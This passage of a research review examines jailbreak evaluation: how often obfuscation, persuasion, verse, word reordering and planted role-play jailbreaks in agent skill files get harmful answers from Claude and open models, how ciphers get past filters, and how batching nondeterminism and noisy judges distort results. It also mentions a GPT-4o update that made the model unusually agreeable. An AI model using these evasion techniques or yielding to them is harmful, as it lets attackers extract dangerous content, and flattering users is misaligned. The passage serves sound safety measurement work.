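Requiring all five judges to agree would lower the rate for persuasion and adaptive search combined from 5.8% to 1.4% on Opus 4.8 and from 8.2% to 4.1% on Fable 5.1. Fable 5 has the lowest rate at every threshold. Opus 4.8 has a higher rate than Fable 5.1 if one or two votes are enough, but a lower rate if all five are required.

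Part of Fable 5's advantage comes from how often it returned an empty response. It gave a non-empty response to 56.1% of the persuasion and search attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. When only non-empty responses are counted, adaptive search succeeded at nearly the same rate on both models, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8, but persuasion succeeded only 0.7% of the time on Fable 5, compared with 3.1% on Opus 4.8. An attacker who gets an empty response has still failed, so the success rates across all attempts are the better measure of risk.

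The institute's researchers conclude that obfuscation alone is no longer a viable attack on frontier models, and their figures support this for the six forms they tested. They did not simulate the system prompts, output filters and monitoring that a deployed product may add, which they expect would lower the rates further.

### Changes of spelling and changes of framing

Persuasion is a useful comparison because it takes a single rewrite and uses ordinary spelling. On Opus 4.8 it succeeded on 3.0% of attempts, about 18 times the rate for static obfuscation. Both rates are per attempt, so extra tries can't explain the difference. Some of the successful examples the researchers describe framed the request as part of security training or as material for parents. Unlike a cipher, which only makes the request harder to read, this framing gives the model a reason to help.

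Persuasion succeeded in 7.6% of attempts on Fable 5.1, compared with 0.4% on the older Fable 5. The gap was almost as wide among attempts that drew a response, at 9.5% to 0.7%, so Fable 5.1's higher response rate explains little of it.

The comparison is flawed because the researchers used a newer attacking model to write the prompts for Fable 5.1, and that model may have been better at persuasion. They give some reasons to doubt that this explains the whole gap. A better attacker should have raised every success rate, but success with child-safety requests under adaptive search fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. They stand by the direction of the change but not its exact size. They did not test static obfuscation on Fable 5.1, so it may or may not have become less effective too.

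Rewriting a request as verse falls somewhere between changing its spelling and changing its framing. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether a harmful request succeeds more often as a poem than as prose with the same meaning. According to *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025), which summarises the results, hand-written poems succeeded 62% of the time across 25 models from nine companies. On some models the rate was 90% or more, while the same requests in prose were readily refused.

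The 62% is far above anything static obfuscation achieved on the Claude models a year later. The models tested were older, which may account for some of the difference. A poet also chooses images, a speaker and a scene, and can make a request sound gentler or less literal. A hand-written poem therefore changes the request's framing as well as its form, and the 62% combines the effects of both.

### Small open models, at 62% and at 1%

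*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the Italian researchers. The study tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, run locally without added filters. Each model received 50 prompts from each of five families: plain requests, role play, hypothetical framing, commands to override the rules, and obfuscation through ciphers, altered spelling and other languages. Each prompt got one response.

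Obfuscation had the highest average success rate, 62.3%, compared with 7.7% for plain requests. Its success rate also varied the least of any family across the models, from 56% to 72%. Hypothetical framing averaged 53.4% but ranged from 18% to 94%.

Most of the responses behind the 62.3% were only partly harmful, with heavy caveats or missing detail. The judge, Phi-4, sorted responses into harmful, partial, refused and confused, and Niloy and Rahaman counted the first two as successes. Phi-4 rated only 7.1% of the responses to obfuscated prompts fully harmful. It was also one of the seven targets, and it was given only the first 500 characters of each response. A non-expert who did a preliminary check found much less harm than Phi-4 had. Niloy and Rahaman acknowledge that the 62.3% is therefore provisional.

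Obfuscation still comes first under the stricter rule, which excludes partial answers, although the numbers are small. The published percentages imply that Phi-4 rated 45 of the 1,750 responses fully harmful, and that 25 of those answered obfuscated prompts. The other 20 came from the 1,400 prompts in the other four families, a rate of 1.4%.

A second judge in the same project had a much simpler fault. It counted a response as a refusal if it was under 50 characters or contained a listed refusal phrase, but the list used only straight apostrophes, so it could miss refusals in which a model wrote "I can’t" with a curly one. It made Llama 3.1 8B seem far less safe than Llama 3 8B, with attack success rates of 40.8% and 16.8% over all 250 prompts. At least 49 of the 102 supposed successes on Llama 3.1 8B were refusals missed in this way, and removing them lowers its rate to about 21%. With Phi-4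 as the judge, the two models had nearly equal rates, 18.4% and 17.2%. The keyword judge also counted many confused attempts at decoding as successes, so it would have been especially misleading about ciphers.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that three simple obfuscations, Base64, ROT13 and removing the vowels, had almost no effect. On five open models without extra defences, they succeeded on an average of 1.3% of 200 harmful requests, compared with 1.9% for the same requests in plain English. The two encodings averaged 0.2%, while removing the vowels, which leaves text that a model can still read, averaged 3.5%.

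Two models appear in both projects, so the choice of model can't explain the disagreement about them.

| Project and measure | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Niloy and Rahaman: obfuscation, partial answers counted | 64% | 56% |
| Niloy and Rahaman: obfuscation, fully harmful answers only | at most 8% | at most 10% |
| Coalson and Hong: plain request | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Coalson and Hong: average of three simple obfuscations | 3.0% | 0.5% |
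| Coalson and Hong: words in a different order | 23% | 82% |

The second row is a maximum because Niloy and Rahaman give the number of fully harmful responses for each model but not for each family on that model. If obfuscation produced all of them, it would have succeeded on 8% or 10% of its prompts. Most of the gap between 64% and 3% therefore comes from how the two projects counted partial answers. Their different requests and forms of obfuscation may explain the rest, since a model that can't decode Base64 may still understand a misspelled word or a request in French.

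Other kinds of obfuscation can still work well on these models. The attack in the last row changes the order of the words and tells the model how to restore the request. It succeeded on 10% to 82% of requests across the five models, while the same judge found almost no successes for Base64 and ROT13. The instructions may matter as much as the reordering, since they help a small model recover a request it would otherwise misread.

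These low rates are harder to reconcile with the result from He and colleagues, whose attack with five fixed encodings succeeded on an average of 88.5% of requests. Its targets included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. The number of tries explains little of the gap, because five independent tries at 1.3% each would succeed on only about 6% of requests. The encodings, the text around them, the targets and the judge could all have contributed to the difference.

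Obfuscation seems to succeed less often than other techniques when people write the attacks. In the red-teaming exercise that Giarrusso and colleagues organised, 48 students attacked Minerva, an open model with 7 billion parameters, mostly in Italian. Of the 139 conversations that used encoding or obfuscation, 13 succeeded (9.4%), the lowest rate of the seven families of technique. Conversations that used no technique succeeded 6.4% of the time, but with so few conversations, chance could explain the difference. Many conversations combined several techniques, so the same conversation could count towards the rates of several families.

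### Obfuscation on top of another jailbreak

An attacker can also disguise a request after weakening the model's refusals in some other way. Manjusha and Emani (2026), in *Poisoned Skills*, studied AI agents that load instructions from text files, which users often download and share. They planted a role-play jailbreak in such a file and asked the agent 270 forbidden questions from the question set of the 2023 study of GPT-3.5. They repeated this with seven open models, including Gemma 4 and Llama 4 Maverick.

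An average of 0.5% of the questions got a forbidden answer with an ordinary file, compared with 44.8% with the planted jailbreak. Adding hidden characters to the questions left the jailbreak's success rate almost unchanged, at 43.4%. A person reading the altered questions would notice nothing odd, so such characters may mainly serve to deceive people or simple filters. Writing the questions in a phonetic alphabet lowered the rate to 30.1%.

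The average conceals large differences between models. Phonetic spelling made no real difference to Gemma 4, which answered 68.9% of the questions without it and 69.3% with it. The rate fell from 31.9% to 0.4% on Llama 4 Maverick and from 22.6% to 1.5% on Phi-4. Manjusha and Emani suggest that some models either can't recover the question from the phonetic text or have learned to refuse it in that form too, but they did not test which. They also changed the format of the planted jailbreak in this condition, which may have weakened it regardless of spelling.

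All these rates come from a single automated judge, Llama Guard 4, which the researchers have not yet checked against human labels. They also never tested either kind of obfuscation without the planted jailbreak, so the experiment measures whether obfuscation adds anything to an attack that already largely works. If a model already answers a plain question, obfuscating the question is unlikely to make it answer more often and may well cause it to misread the question.

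### Ciphers built to get past a filter

Expert attackers still use ciphers. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a paper from Anthropic, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gathered 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Nineteen of the 28 used ciphers to disguise both the request and the response.

The researchers applied each jailbreak to 25 harmful biology prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and checked whether Anthropic's latest deployed filter blocked the exchange. The filter blocked nearly all exchanges for most jailbreaks, but some complex ciphers got 52% to 92% of the prompts past it. An automated search for text to add to the prompts, which left the questions readable, got 92% to 100% past.

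These percentages include every exchange that got past the filter, even if it contained a refusal or a useless answer, while the Italian institute's panel counted only harmful responses. With 25 prompts, each one moves the rate by 4 points, but the contrast between simple and complex ciphers is too large for that to matter much. The institute's researchers applied six ready-made forms to every request, whereas many of the ciphers in Anthropic's collection came from people who had worked on getting past its safeguards and presumably kept the ones that worked.

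This was also a test of the filter rather than of the model's own refusals, whereas the small open models had only their own refusals as protection.

### Which explanation fits

Base64's success rates roughly follow the rise and fall that mismatched generalization predicts. It rarely worked on small open models but worked on about half of Chu and colleagues' requests with GPT-4. Static obfuscation, a category that includes encodings, now almost never works on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. The low rates on small and recent models probably have different causes. Small models often can't read the request, whereas recent Claude models can decode even some complex ciphers. In the transcripts Zhu and colleagues examined, Opus 4.5 read several ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not.

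The decline could have happened even if developers didn't train the models on each encoding. The Italian institute tested only harmful requests, so its results can't rule out that the models refuse most encoded text, harmless or harmful. A model may also become harder to fool with many forms of obfuscation at once without seeing examples of them.

Coalson and Hong provide some evidence for this second possibility. Their method disables a model's refusal direction, trains the model to refuse harmful requests without it, and repeats the process so that the model learns several separate ways to refuse. The training didn't target particular attacks, yet the average success rate for requests with reordered words fell from about 39% to 5%. If a model can resist a disguise its training didn't target, a list of the disguises covered in training isn't enough to predict which ones will work.

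They also looked at why reordering worked so well on a version of Gemma 2 9B that others had safety-trained without making it any less vulnerable. The attack reduced the activity of the model's refusal direction by 96.4%. When they restored that activity, the attack's success rate dropped from 82% to zero, while adding a random direction of the same size left it at 80%. Evidently the model could still refuse, but the reordered requests failed to trigger refusal. This fits mismatched generalization, although the refusal signal could have weakened even if the safety training had covered reordered requests.

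Measurement explains much of the disagreement between the projects. A stricter rule reduces 62.3% to 7.1%, and counting requests instead of attempts reduces a 50-fold difference to about eightfold. But the form of the request also made a real difference in Coalson and Hong's tests, which used the same judge and models for each attack and one response to each prompt. Their encodings succeeded 0.2% of the time on average, and their reordered requests about 39%.

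The chance view is the hardest to assess on the newest models, because it concerns what happens after many attempts. Coalson and Hong found that random misspellings succeeded on 98% of requests to Llama 2 7B and 82% of requests to Gemma 2 2B when they allowed 7,200 attempts at each, although a single plain request almost never worked. The Italian institute made only six attempts per request on Opus 4.8. If every request had the same 0.17% chance of success on each attempt, about 82% of requests would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. If all the successes came from a few easy requests, that share would stay near 1%. The 80 successes are consistent with both possibilities, and only a test with many more attempts per request could distinguish them.

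## Whether a wording that worked once works again

Testers who get a harmful answer usually send the same text again to check the result. When Hughes and colleagues did this with randomly misspelled requests, most repeats failed. Four things can differ between two attempts with identical text: the random draws that pick each token, the arithmetic behind the probabilities, the system that the provider runs under the model's name, and the judge's verdict. The judge can count a response as a success on one attempt and an identical response as a failure on the next.

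### Random draws and rounding errors

Above temperature 0, two responses to the same text can differ from the first word. Safeguards can add more randomness. When a model screens each request as part of writing its answer, it makes a new safety judgement on every attempt, and that judgement can vary. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Depth, Not Breadth* that one such defence stopped 99.8% of attempts, but an attacker who could repeat requests still succeeded on 12 of 100.

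Testers who run a model on their own computers can fix the seed, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that this controls the sampling, not the arithmetic. Suppose the software draws a number between 0 and 1, and the model opens with a refusal if the number is below 0.90000. A draw of 0.90003 then produces an answer, but if the model calculates the threshold as 0.90005 on the next run, the same draw produces a refusal.

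The threshold can move because computers round their results. A computer that rounded every number to three significant digits would get different totals for 1,000 + 4 + 4 depending on the order of the additions. If it started with 1,000 + 4, it would round 1,004 to 1,000, then lose the second 4 in the same way. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,008 and round that to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model does an enormous number of additions for each token, and their order can still affect the last digits.

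Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that when a model generates text, graphics chips do not add up the results of their parallel calculations in whatever order they finish, which is a common explanation for why the same prompt can get different answers. The company, which develops AI models, repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same result every time.

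The order of addition changes because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software adds numbers in an order suited to the size of the batch. That size depends on how busy the server is, so the text one user receives can depend on how many other people are using the model at that moment.

Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated the effect by asking a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 had "Queens, New York" and eight had "New York City". When the company switched to batch-invariant kernels, routines that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were the same.

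### How evenly split the model has to be

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close two tokens' scores must be for batching to change which one the model chooses. A model gives every token a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. If two tokens' scores differ by g, the odds are e^g to 1 in favour of the higher-scoring token.

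In one comparison, a small Qwen model processed the same text both alone and in a batch of 32. Its top choice of next token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%. At all 62, the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart, which means a split of about 51 to 49 or closer. If a refusal has a 90% chance and an answer 10%, their scores are 2.2 apart, and rounding errors of this size couldn't reverse the order.

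The result depends on how many digits the computer keeps. In a second test on the same model, the float16 format produced 45 changes, and bfloat16, which keeps fewer digits, produced 320. Bfloat16's rounding errors were eight times as large and could occasionally reverse a split of about 59 to 41. The longer float32 format produced no changes but needs roughly twice the memory and computing.

Small rates per token add up over a long response. If changes were independent, a rate of 0.19% per token would alter at least one token in about 43% of 300-token responses. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had a model solve maths problems, 53.8% of its solutions differed somewhere between the two batch sizes.

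A tester can easily miss the effect. With texts of 512 tokens, the same Qwen model gave identical results at every batch size tried, but with 384 tokens, its results were identical only in batches of 32. So even if one prompt gives the same result every time, a longer or shorter one may not.

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, may be more vulnerable to small rounding differences. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that such differences near the start can lead to quite different chains of reasoning. The number and type of chips also affected the responses.

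### Whether batching changes refusals

Most changes of wording have nothing to do with safety. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether batching also changes refusals. The main experiment used three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters at temperature 0. Changing the batch changed an automated scorer's label on 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of ordinary questions.

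Kadadekar then read 63 of the cases where the label had changed and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour. Many of the others were refusals in slightly different words, which the scorer had labelled differently. This correction lowers the overall rate to about 0.16%.

In a larger test of 15 models, the rate for safety prompts ranged from 0% to 2.39%. Answers became refusals 159 times and refusals became answers 81 times, so batching did not generally make these models less safe. These figures come from automated scoring without the same correction.

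The clearest evidence about the cause comes from 55 prompts whose labels had changed in the main experiment. With ordinary software, 22 changed label again, but none did with batch-invariant kernels, and the text of every response stayed the same. Only one person checked the labels, and the models were small, but the comparison used the same prompts and type of hardware.

Providers could therefore remove this source of variation, but their servers would run more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode based on the same idea in SGLang, a widely used program for running models. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with its improved deterministic kernels. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for deterministic output can force the whole batch onto the slower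 routines and reduce the server's output by 56%.

Outside testers can't choose the kernels for a hosted model. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at Qualcomm, sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature 0. The responses matched exactly 98.5% of the time on Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% on Sonnet 4.6.

### Changes behind a fixed name

The name of a hosted model covers its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its filters, any hidden instructions and the machines it runs on. A provider can change any of these without changing the name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days, and the model kept the same name throughout. A jailbreak found during those days might have stopped working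 only because the update was gone.

Ristea and Mavroudis also sent OpenAI the same request 69,600 times over two months, spread evenly over six model names, with the temperature at 0 and the seed fixed. Each response came with a fingerprint, a code that identifies the configuration that produced it. They counted 37 to 223 fingerprints per name, and no fingerprint accounted for more than 19% of a name's responses. Even names with a date, which testers use because the version is supposed to stay fixed, had dozens of fingerprints.

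A new fingerprint may reflect a change in hardware or software rather than a new model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for changes in the output itself. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, each one a model at a particular provider. They recorded the probabilities of the first token of each reply and compared each day's average with the next day's. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, and none of OpenAI's 19 endpoints was among them.

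The two projects covered different periods, and Chauvin and colleagues deliberately ignored small shifts. Still, the results are compatible if most of OpenAI's fingerprints reflect differences in equipment that barely affect the output. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 involved open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host. A tester who needs a stable target is therefore safer running such a model locally than using a hosted copy.

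Across all endpoints, the rate was 0.86 changes per year, so a tester who repeats a jailbreak after a month has roughly a 7% chance of testing a changed system. The real chance may well be higher, because a new filter that blocked a jailbreak but let the letter "x" through would not appear in these measurements.

The timing of failures can help identify their cause. If chance is responsible, successes and failures should be mixed together. If the provider has fixed the problem, the jailbreak should work some of the time up to a certain date and then stop.

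### Twenty responses to each request

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much refusals vary when the wording stays the same. He sent 876 plain harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

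The table gives the share of requests that received more than one label. In the four temperature columns, only the seed varied.

| Model | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1 | All 20 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

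The last column is higher partly because 20 responses give more opportunities for a change than five, just as any-of-k rates rise with k.

On average, 24.9% of requests changed label at least once in 20 responses. Many of these changes were between refusal and partial help. If partial help counts as a refusal, so that only full compliance is a success, the figure drops to 11.4%.

In Larsen's counts, 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model (13%) produced full compliance at least once in 20 attempts. The 11.4% figure implies that only about 55 of them (1.6% of all combinations) did so all 20 times. Most combinations that succeeded at least once could therefore fail when a tester tried them again.

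Copyright requests were by far the least stable. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses shared a label. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. Depending on the model and the judge, between 59 and 125 of the 876 requests were unstable, so copyright requests probably account for most of them. Larsen suggests that the instability reflects uncertainty in the models about whether reproducing protected text is harmful. These responses may also be harder to label, since a response can quote a few lines and summarise the rest.

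The overall figures are therefore weaker evidence about dangerous requests than they seem. A test set with no copyright requests would probably have shown far fewer changes, and one made up of borderline requests might have shown more.

Larsen also calculated how often a single response gives the same label as the majority of all 20. For Llama 3.1 8B, with a larger Llama model as the judge, the answer was 92.5%. When he compared responses only with others at the same temperature, the agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. (The majority there came from five responses.)

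The majority result over repeated attempts is a lenient standard for jailbreak testing. If a model refuses a request 15 times and complies five times, the majority label is a refusal, so a test that runs the request once and gets a refusal counts as accurate. But an attacker who could try several times would probably get an answer. A benchmark can therefore agree well with the majority labels and still miss many requests that occasionally succeed.

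### Requiring every verdict to agree

A single success may be luck, so a stricter test can require several in a row. Monteuuis and colleagues did this with four attacks, including random rewording and TAP, on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded k verdicts for each jailbreak prompt and counted a success only if all k were "harmful".

Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, target and judge. The success rate of one attack, PAIR, fell from 96% to 80%. Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks work less well than single verdicts suggest.

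But the fall disappeared completely when they set the judge's temperature to 0. The target model was still running at temperature 0.5, so new responses would have produced at least some variation. The lack of any suggests that the judge was evaluating the same stored response ten times. Although parts of the paper describe k as repeated attempts, the fall reflects the judge's consistency, not whether the jailbreak would work again.

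A noisy judge can also reject real successes under this rule. Suppose every response is harmful and the judge recognises this 98% of the time, independently on each reading. The measured success rate is 98% with one reading but about 82% (0.98^10) with ten, even though every jailbreak worked. The stricter rule also removes false alarms, so the size of the fall doesn't show whether it removed more false alarms or more real successes.

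Monteuuis and colleagues found an extreme case with Crescendo, an attack carried out over a conversation. With ten verdicts required, its success rate was 86% at a judge temperature of 0 and 32% at a judge temperature of 1.

The test set was also very small. The main text mentions ten prompts and an appendix gives 1,000, but ten looks right because the researchers partly attribute one large difference between seeds to having only ten prompts. Ten prompts with five seeds each make 50 runs, so a fall of 12 percentage points would amount to six runs.

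Another part of the experiment did use new responses. The researchers required a wording to succeed up to ten times in a row, with a new seed each time, before accepting it as a jailbreak. Wordings that passed this stricter selection did 12 to 30 points better when success later required ten harmful verdicts from the judge. We would expect this if wordings differ in reliability. One that works half the time has about a 0.1% chance of ten successes in a row, while one that works 95% of the time has a 60% chance. But the judge was noisy in this test too, so the selection may also have favoured wordings whose responses were easy to judge.

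### How much comes from the target and how much from the judge

Larsen measures the judge's share more directly. At temperature 0, some requests produced five identical responses, so any difference in their labels must have come from the judge.

| At temperature 0 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with five identical responses | 643 | 154 |
| Of these, requests with mixed labels | 1 (0.2%) | 9 (5.8%) |
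| All requests with mixed labels | about 45 | 81 |

The judge therefore caused at least nine of the 81 label changes on Qwen2.5, or 11%. The true number is probably higher, since the judge could also be inconsistent on responses that were not identical. If it produced mixed labels for 5.8% of all 876 requests, it would account for about 51 of the 81. The same calculation for Llama gives only one or two of 45. Both estimates are rough, because a model may be more likely to repeat itself exactly when it gives a short, standard refusal, which is easy to judge.

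The target model accounts for more of the inconsistency in labels at higher temperatures. The share of requests with mixed labels, averaged over the four models, rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. The judge's settings stayed the same, so the increase of about 12 points must come from more varied responses. Some of those responses may have differed only in ways that led the judge to mislabel them, but the simplest explanation is that the models switched between refusing and helping more often.

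A comparison of judges also suggests that randomness in the judge's sampling isn't the main cause of mixed labels. The Claude judge ran at its default temperature of 1 and the larger Llama judge at 0, yet the Llama judge's labels were mixed for 32% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 27.3% for the Claude judge's. When Larsen kept only responses on which both judges agreed, for the two models they had both labelled, the share of requests with mixed labels fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. He warns against treating the difference as judge error, since this step also removes responses that really were borderline.

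For plain requests to small models, the target probably causes most of the instability at temperature 1. At temperature 0, the judge may cause anywhere from a small share to more than half of it, depending on the model. In the test by Monteuuis and colleagues, the judge caused the whole fall. These results don't show how much the target and the judge each contribute when an obfuscated request fails to work again on a current hosted model, because Larsen did not test obfuscation and neither project ran jailbreaks on hosted models.

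### An experiment that would separate them

To separate the two, a tester needs several responses to each wording and several verdicts on each response. Let q be the chance that the judge flags a particular response as harmful, and let p be the average of q over all the responses that a wording might produce. The variance of a single verdict on a single response is p(1 − p), and it splits into two parts:

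p(1 − p) = average of q(1 − q) + variance of q.

The judge contributes the average of q(1 − q), which measures how uncertain the verdict is once the response is fixed. The target contributes the variance of q, which measures how much its responses differ in how harmful the judge rates them.

The table shows two wordings that each succeed half the time. Wording A produces either clear refusals or clearly harmful answers, while every response to wording B is borderline.

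| | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the judge flags a response (q) | 0% or 100% | always 50% |
| Success rate with one verdict per response (p) | 50% | 50% |
| Two verdicts on the same response disagree | never | half the time |
| Verdicts on two different responses disagree | half the time | half the time |
| Judge's share of the variance | 0% | 100% |

A tester who collects one verdict per response can't tell whether a wording's verdicts vary because the responses differ or because the judge is inconsistent. With two verdicts per response, the tester can calculate the judge's share of that variation by dividing the rate at which verdicts disagree on the same response by the rate at which they disagree on different responses to that wording.

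*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) made a similar calculation for models that score the quality of answers. Differences between repeated scores for the same question accounted for 44.7% of the variance, and differences between questions accounted for the other 55.3%. Safety judges may be more consistent. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for models that handle images and text, scored identical responses three times and found very little variation in most models' results. But a model's average score can stay almost the same while individual verdicts change in both directions, and a red team usually cares about individual verdicts.

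For jailbreaks, the experiment could use a few hundred wordings of the same requests, some plain and some obfuscated, on a model the tester runs locally. Batch-invariant kernels would remove the effect of batching, and the tester could measure that effect with a second run using ordinary kernels at temperature 0. Twenty responses per wording and five verdicts per response would probably be enough to estimate both parts of the variance across the whole set, though not precisely for every wording.

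People would also need to label some of the responses. Larsen recommends a deterministic judge, which would remove random changes of verdict but can still make the same mistake every time. It can also label two equivalent refusals differently because they are worded differently, as Kadadekar's scorer did, and the calculation above would count that difference as part of the target's share. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures a judge's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with people for much the same reason.

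On a hosted model, the tester can't keep the kernels constant or prevent updates. Alternating the plain and obfuscated wordings, instead of sending one group after the other, would at least ensure that an unannounced change affected both groups at about the same point in the test.

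## Whether an obfuscated request gets a useful answer

A model that doesn't refuse an encoded request still has to decode it, work out an answer and, with some jailbreaks, encode the reply. A mistake at any step can make the reply useless. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts responses to jailbreaks into five categories, which the table applies to the egg question.

| Category | Response to "How do I boil an egg?" |
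|---|---|
| Refused | I can't help with that. |
| Irrelevant | To make pancakes, whisk flour, milk and eggs. |
| Unhelpful | Prepare the egg, heat it and stop when it is ready. |
| Incorrect | Leave the egg in cold water for ten minutes until it sets. |
| Successful | Lower the egg into boiling water and take it out after ten minutes for a firm yolk. |

A keyword judge would count the last four as successes. Better judges also make this mistake. Liu and colleagues found that judges based on GPT-4 overstated success rates on older models such as GPT-4o mini by an average of 27%. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) had already reported that many apparent jailbreaks were hallucinations, in which the model made up its answer.

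### The Scots Gaelic result

In 2023, Yong and colleagues reported that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time on GPT-4. Their paper showed the alarming-looking opening of one response to a request for help building an explosive.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, sent GPT-4 the same text. The response began much like the published one, and at first they thought they had replicated the result, as Bowen, Emmons and colleagues (2024) recount in *How to evaluate jailbreak methods*. But the rest was a vague plan to choose a design, gather materials, build the device and test it. The three full responses they published, all at temperature 0, contained no useful information about explosives. One request isn't enough to correct the 43% figure, but it shows how misleading the first few lines of a response can be.

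They then developed StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests with a scoring method that takes the quality of the answer into account. A judge model decides whether the response is a refusal (1 for yes, 0 for no) and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

Nguyen and colleagues write the rescaled score of a response that isn't a refusal as (s + c − 2)/8, where s and c are the original ratings. A fairly convincing answer (4) with little detail (2) scores 0.5. Under the judge's instructions, a response with no specific help counts as a refusal and scores zero.

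Souly and colleagues compared scores from several automated judges with the median ratings that five paid labellers gave 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, StrongREJECT differed from the human rating by 0.08 on average and keyword matching by 0.58. Many jailbreaks with reported success rates near 100% scored below 0.2 on the three models the researchers tested.

StrongREJECT doesn't rate correctness separately, so a wrong answer could get full marks if it was precise and confident. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also argue that irrelevant material a jailbreak adds to the response can easily distort its scores.

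### Refusing and failing

A low StrongREJECT score can mean that the model refused or that it complied but gave an unhelpful answer. Souly and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 37 jailbreaks, to isolate the second case.

In the first, they sent the harmful requests to Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained it to stop refusing, so any drop in its score had to come from worse answers. In the second, they applied the jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and gave them to GPT-4o. It answered 75% of the plain questions correctly, and nearly all the jailbreaks lowered its accuracy. Its accuracy fell below 15% with every version of Base64 they tried. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so GPT-4o must often have failed to give a readable choice.

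In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best avoided refusals on ordinary models tended to reduce answer quality the most. Souly and colleagues took this as evidence that getting past safety training usually makes a model less capable.

Their measure of refusal weakens that conclusion, because keyword matching counted garbled replies as willingness to help. A model that can't read a cipher may produce many garbled replies and few correct answers, which would look like a trade-off even if the cipher did nothing to weaken refusal. There were also exceptions, since Persuasion and PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, got the highest scores.

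### Measuring the jailbreak tax

Grading harmful answers takes expertise, and testers rarely know how well the model would have answered without its safety training. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems in *The Jailbreak Tax* by making models refuse questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse maths or biology questions, then used jailbreaks to get answers.

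The test of Claude 3.5 Haiku relied on the model's existing safety training and used maths problems reworded to sound dangerous, such as adding up bombs instead of apples. A second set, reworded with unicorns and other harmless oddities, showed how much of the difficulty came from the strange wording.

They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of the model's original accuracy that a jailbreak removes:

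tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy.

The jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions that the model answered, so refusals don't affect it. Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, originally solved 93.9% of a set of school maths problems. The tax for PAIR was 91%, so only about 8% of the answers PAIR obtained were correct.

Some of that loss may come from PAIR's rewriting of the prompt rather than from the target model. If a rewrite drops a number, the problem becomes impossible to solve. Nikolić and colleagues were aware of this risk and also tested a version of PAIR with instructions to leave the question unchanged.

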